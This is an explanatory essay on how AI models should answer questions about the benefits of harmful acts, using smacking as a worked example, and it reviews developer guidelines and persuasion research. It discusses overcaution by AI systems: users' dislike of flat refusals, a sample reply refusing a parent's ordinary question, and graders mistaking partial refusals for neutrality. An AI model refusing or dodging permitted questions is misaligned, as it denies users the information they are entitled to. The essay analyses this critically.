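OpenAI discouraged both refusing and lecturing. It said that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda". It also said that a model should avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view, but should not offer "blanket condemnation". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That rule could apply to any question about the benefits of a harmful act, because such a question assumes the act has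 benefits.

Under a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences". It should not replace the user's judgment with its own, which OpenAI describes as "risking paternalism or worse". Mentioning drawbacks the user did not ask about would be consistent with this passage, unless the model also left out benefits to steer the user. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

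Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells its Claude models, by default, to give balanced information on political questions, keep their political opinions to themselves unless asked, and present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Nearly everyone condemns slavery, so this rule does not require balance there. Claude should also give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it, so its answers, too, depend heavily on the request.

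Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides and comparing the replies. For example, one user might ask for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and another for an essay opposing them. Two equally forceful one-sided essays would do well, because the test measures whether the model treats the two users alike, not whether either user reads both sides.

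Anthropic checked its automated grading by having OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes scored a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader can therefore mistake a partial refusal for neutrality.

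In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order under which US federal agencies should buy only "unbiased" and "truth-seeking" models, according to the summary in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that adjusts a model to win contracts may sell the same model to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic drew attention to its work on even-handedness as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The order's two requirements are hard to satisfy together when the evidence favors one side of a public dispute, because people on the other side may see an accurate answer as biased.

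### What users approve of

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* has the most detailed results on what users will accept. It covers 20 issues where Americans disagree more about values than facts, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The researchers took questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and had AI models answer them. The balanced replies had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

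Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated one reply without knowing which model had written it. The table shows participants' average approval of GPT-5.4's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
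| No special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Both sides liked the balanced reply almost as much as one that agreed with them, and much more than one that disagreed. On fairness, participants rated the balanced reply at most 2 percent lower than the one that agreed with them.

The loss was larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced reply than for the reply that took their side. Liberals' approval was 14 percent lower on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Some people also felt that weighing the costs and benefits of a moral problem was dehumanizing. Such complaints may be more common when the subject is a harmful act.

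The researchers chose issues that closely divide opinion, and their standard of neutrality gives the two sides equal weight. If 95 percent of people condemn an act and 5 percent defend it, a developer following that standard would try to please the 5 percent as much as the 95 percent. The researchers note that each side could instead be weighted by its size. The closing sentence about reasonable disagreement would also be wrong for an act like torture.

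People also rated neutral answers more highly in a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that more than 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of 24 models' replies to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the replies less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust and use the model. Hall cautions that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or be correct and seem biased.

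Neither study measured whether people's opinions changed, though some participants praised replies for giving them a new perspective. After reading one model's ordinary reply about the minimum wage, a participant in the first study wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before." Approval can also be a misleading sign of persuasion, since the least trusted chatbot in Song and colleagues' study changed the most minds.

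### Refusals and partial answers

Users dislike flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge replies to potentially harmful requests. Partial answers, which gave general information without actionable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's reason for asking had little effect on these reactions.

Like the approval studies, this experiment measured people's opinions of the reply, not of the subject. The closest evidence on attitudes comes from control groups in persuasion experiments. These groups read nothing relevant, and their average opinions usually change very little. A refusal should have a similarly small direct effect, unless the user takes it as a sign that the assistant disapproves of the act or has something to hide.

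The indirect effect could be larger, because a user who gets no answer may look for one elsewhere. Suppose one in five refused users then reads a persuasive article in favour of the act, and it moves them seven points out of 100, about as far as the 200-word messages moved people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. The average shift among all refused users would be 1.4 points toward the act. A list whose two sides cancelled out would do less harm. If the users found an article against the act instead, the refusal would do less harm than the list.

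### Warnings that sound like orders

A one-sided warning can provoke reactance, or resentment at being pushed. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies that measured it. Many of them compared forceful wording, such as "you must stop", with milder wording, such as "you might consider stopping". Forceful wording made people angrier (a correlation of 0.21) and led to more negative thoughts about the message (0.17). People who were angrier (−0.23) or had more negative thoughts (−0.18) were less persuaded.

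If anger is what made people resist, multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces a message's persuasiveness. The result is about −0.05, the same as O'Keefe's average reduction for an unanswered objection. An assistant could therefore lose as much persuasiveness by ordering readers about as by listing benefits without rebutting them. The estimate may be too high, since some people probably got angry because they already disagreed with the message.

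These results concern wording, not whether a message gives one side or two. A message can be one-sided without telling anyone what to do, as in "Smacking is linked to aggression." Describing the gains from following advice instead of the losses from ignoring it made no detectable difference to reactance (−0.02), so a positively worded warning may not help if it still sounds like an order.

### What research has found about smacking

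A parent might ask an assistant, "What are the benefits of smacking children?" Many parents smack their children, and more than 60 countries ban it. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 75 studies, Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor found that children whose parents smacked them did worse on 13 of 17 outcomes, including aggression and mental health, and did not do reliably better on any.

Most of these studies show a link but do not establish causation. Children who misbehave more may get smacked more, which would produce a link even if smacking did nothing. When researchers follow children over time and account for how they behaved at the start, the links get much smaller. Robert Larzelere and other critics consider the remaining links trivial. Anja Heilmann and colleagues reviewed 69 studies that followed children over time and concluded in *The Lancet* in 2021 that physical punishment predicts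 more behaviour problems later and does not predict any improvement.

There is some evidence that smacking has one short-term benefit. In small clinical trials in the 1980s, parents of very disobedient young children used a brief smack to make them stay in time-out. The smack worked, but so did briefly keeping the child in a room behind a barrier.

### Five answers to the same question

An assistant could answer the parent in at least five ways.

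| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about hitting children." |
| One-sided warning | "You must never smack a child. Smacking is linked to aggression and poor mental health, and many countries ban it." |
| Bare list | "Benefits: it can stop misbehaviour at once, and it takes little time. Drawbacks: it hurts the child, and it is linked to aggression." |
| List with rebuttals | "Some parents smack because it stops misbehaviour at once. It can, but so can a time-out. Others believe it teaches good behaviour, but studies that follow children over time have not found this." |
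| Weighted answer | "Smacking can stop misbehaviour at once, though a time-out can too. There is no good evidence that it improves behaviour in the long run. Most studies link it to aggression and poor mental health, but researchers disagree about how much of this it causes. Whether it is ever acceptable is also a moral question, and many countries ban it." |

The bare list is accurate but hides the most useful information, which is that other methods can achieve the same benefit. The list with rebuttals challenges only the arguments for smacking, so it is a refutational two-sided message rather than a balanced answer. The weighted answer includes the dispute over causes, which favours smacking, because leaving it out would overstate the evidence against smacking.

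OpenAI's 2025 rules point toward the weighted answer. Whether smacking improves behaviour is a factual question, so the model should follow the evidence. Many people see whether a parent may smack a child as more like a contested moral question, such as euthanasia, than a settled one, such as slavery, so the model should describe laws and norms without taking a stance. Someone who considers smacking a violation of children's rights would group it with slavery and want the model to condemn it. Anthropic's rule leads to a similar answer, because people disagree about the morality of smacking but Claude must still be accurate about the research. A developer who cared only about approval from both sides might prefer the bare list of pros and cons.

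### Likely effects on three readers

No experiment has compared these five answers, so the predictions below come from studies of other subjects. Predictions marked (E) extrapolate furthest, because they rely on studies of a different kind of message or reader.

| Form | Convinced opponent of smacking | Undecided parent | Convinced supporter of smacking | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No change (E) | No change, unless they look elsewhere (E) | No change, but some annoyance (E) | Control groups in persuasion experiments; ratings of refusals |
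| One-sided warning | Stays opposed, but is poorly prepared for counterarguments | Moves against smacking | Moves slightly against smacking, less if the wording is forceful | Persuasion, inoculation and reactance experiments |
| Bare list | Little change, but may think smacking is more widely accepted (E) | May become more hesitant (E) | Little change, but may defend smacking more openly (E) | Experiments with mixed arguments, expert comments, personal goals and public excuses |
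| List with rebuttals | Stays opposed and is better prepared for counterarguments | Moves against smacking, perhaps slightly more than after a warning | May become more open to reconsidering (E) | Inoculation experiments; comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages |
| Weighted answer | Stays opposed, with a more accurate idea of the evidence (E) | Moves toward what the evidence supports | Moves toward what the evidence supports (E) | Weight-of-evidence experiments; study of believers in homeopathy |

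The choice of answer probably matters most to the undecided parent. Opponents and supporters have already made up their minds, and neither the mixed reports on the death penalty nor Velez and Liu's lists made committed people more extreme on average. An undecided parent may never have heard that smacking is linked to aggression, or that a time-out can work as quickly. The prediction that a bare list makes this parent hesitate is based on Nenkov and Gollwitzer's undecided participants, who thought of the reasons themselves.

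Xu and Petty's results favour acknowledging the case for smacking when answering a convinced supporter of it. Liekefett and Becker's results with believers in homeopathy instead favour giving only the scientific consensus. If supporters of smacking respond like those believers, a politely worded warning might persuade them better than a weighted answer.

Yet the supporter has probably seen smacking work, so an answer that omits this may lose credibility, as the army's radio talk did with soldiers who were counting on Russian help. Believers in homeopathy may also have seen the remedy seem to work, and the consensus text still persuaded many of them. But smacking really can stop misbehaviour at once, so an assistant that denied this would be wrong, and a parent could find that out at home.

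A supporter of smacking who reads the weighted answer could seize on the dispute over causes and conclude that nobody knows whether smacking does harm. The answer could add that the dispute is about the size of the harm, and that neither side has shown a long-term benefit. That would be more precise, but not quite fair to critics who think the harm may be close to zero. An explanation of how to use time-out might be a better addition. The parent who asked about benefits presumably wants a child to behave, and the explanation would help with that whether or not the parent changes their mind about smacking.
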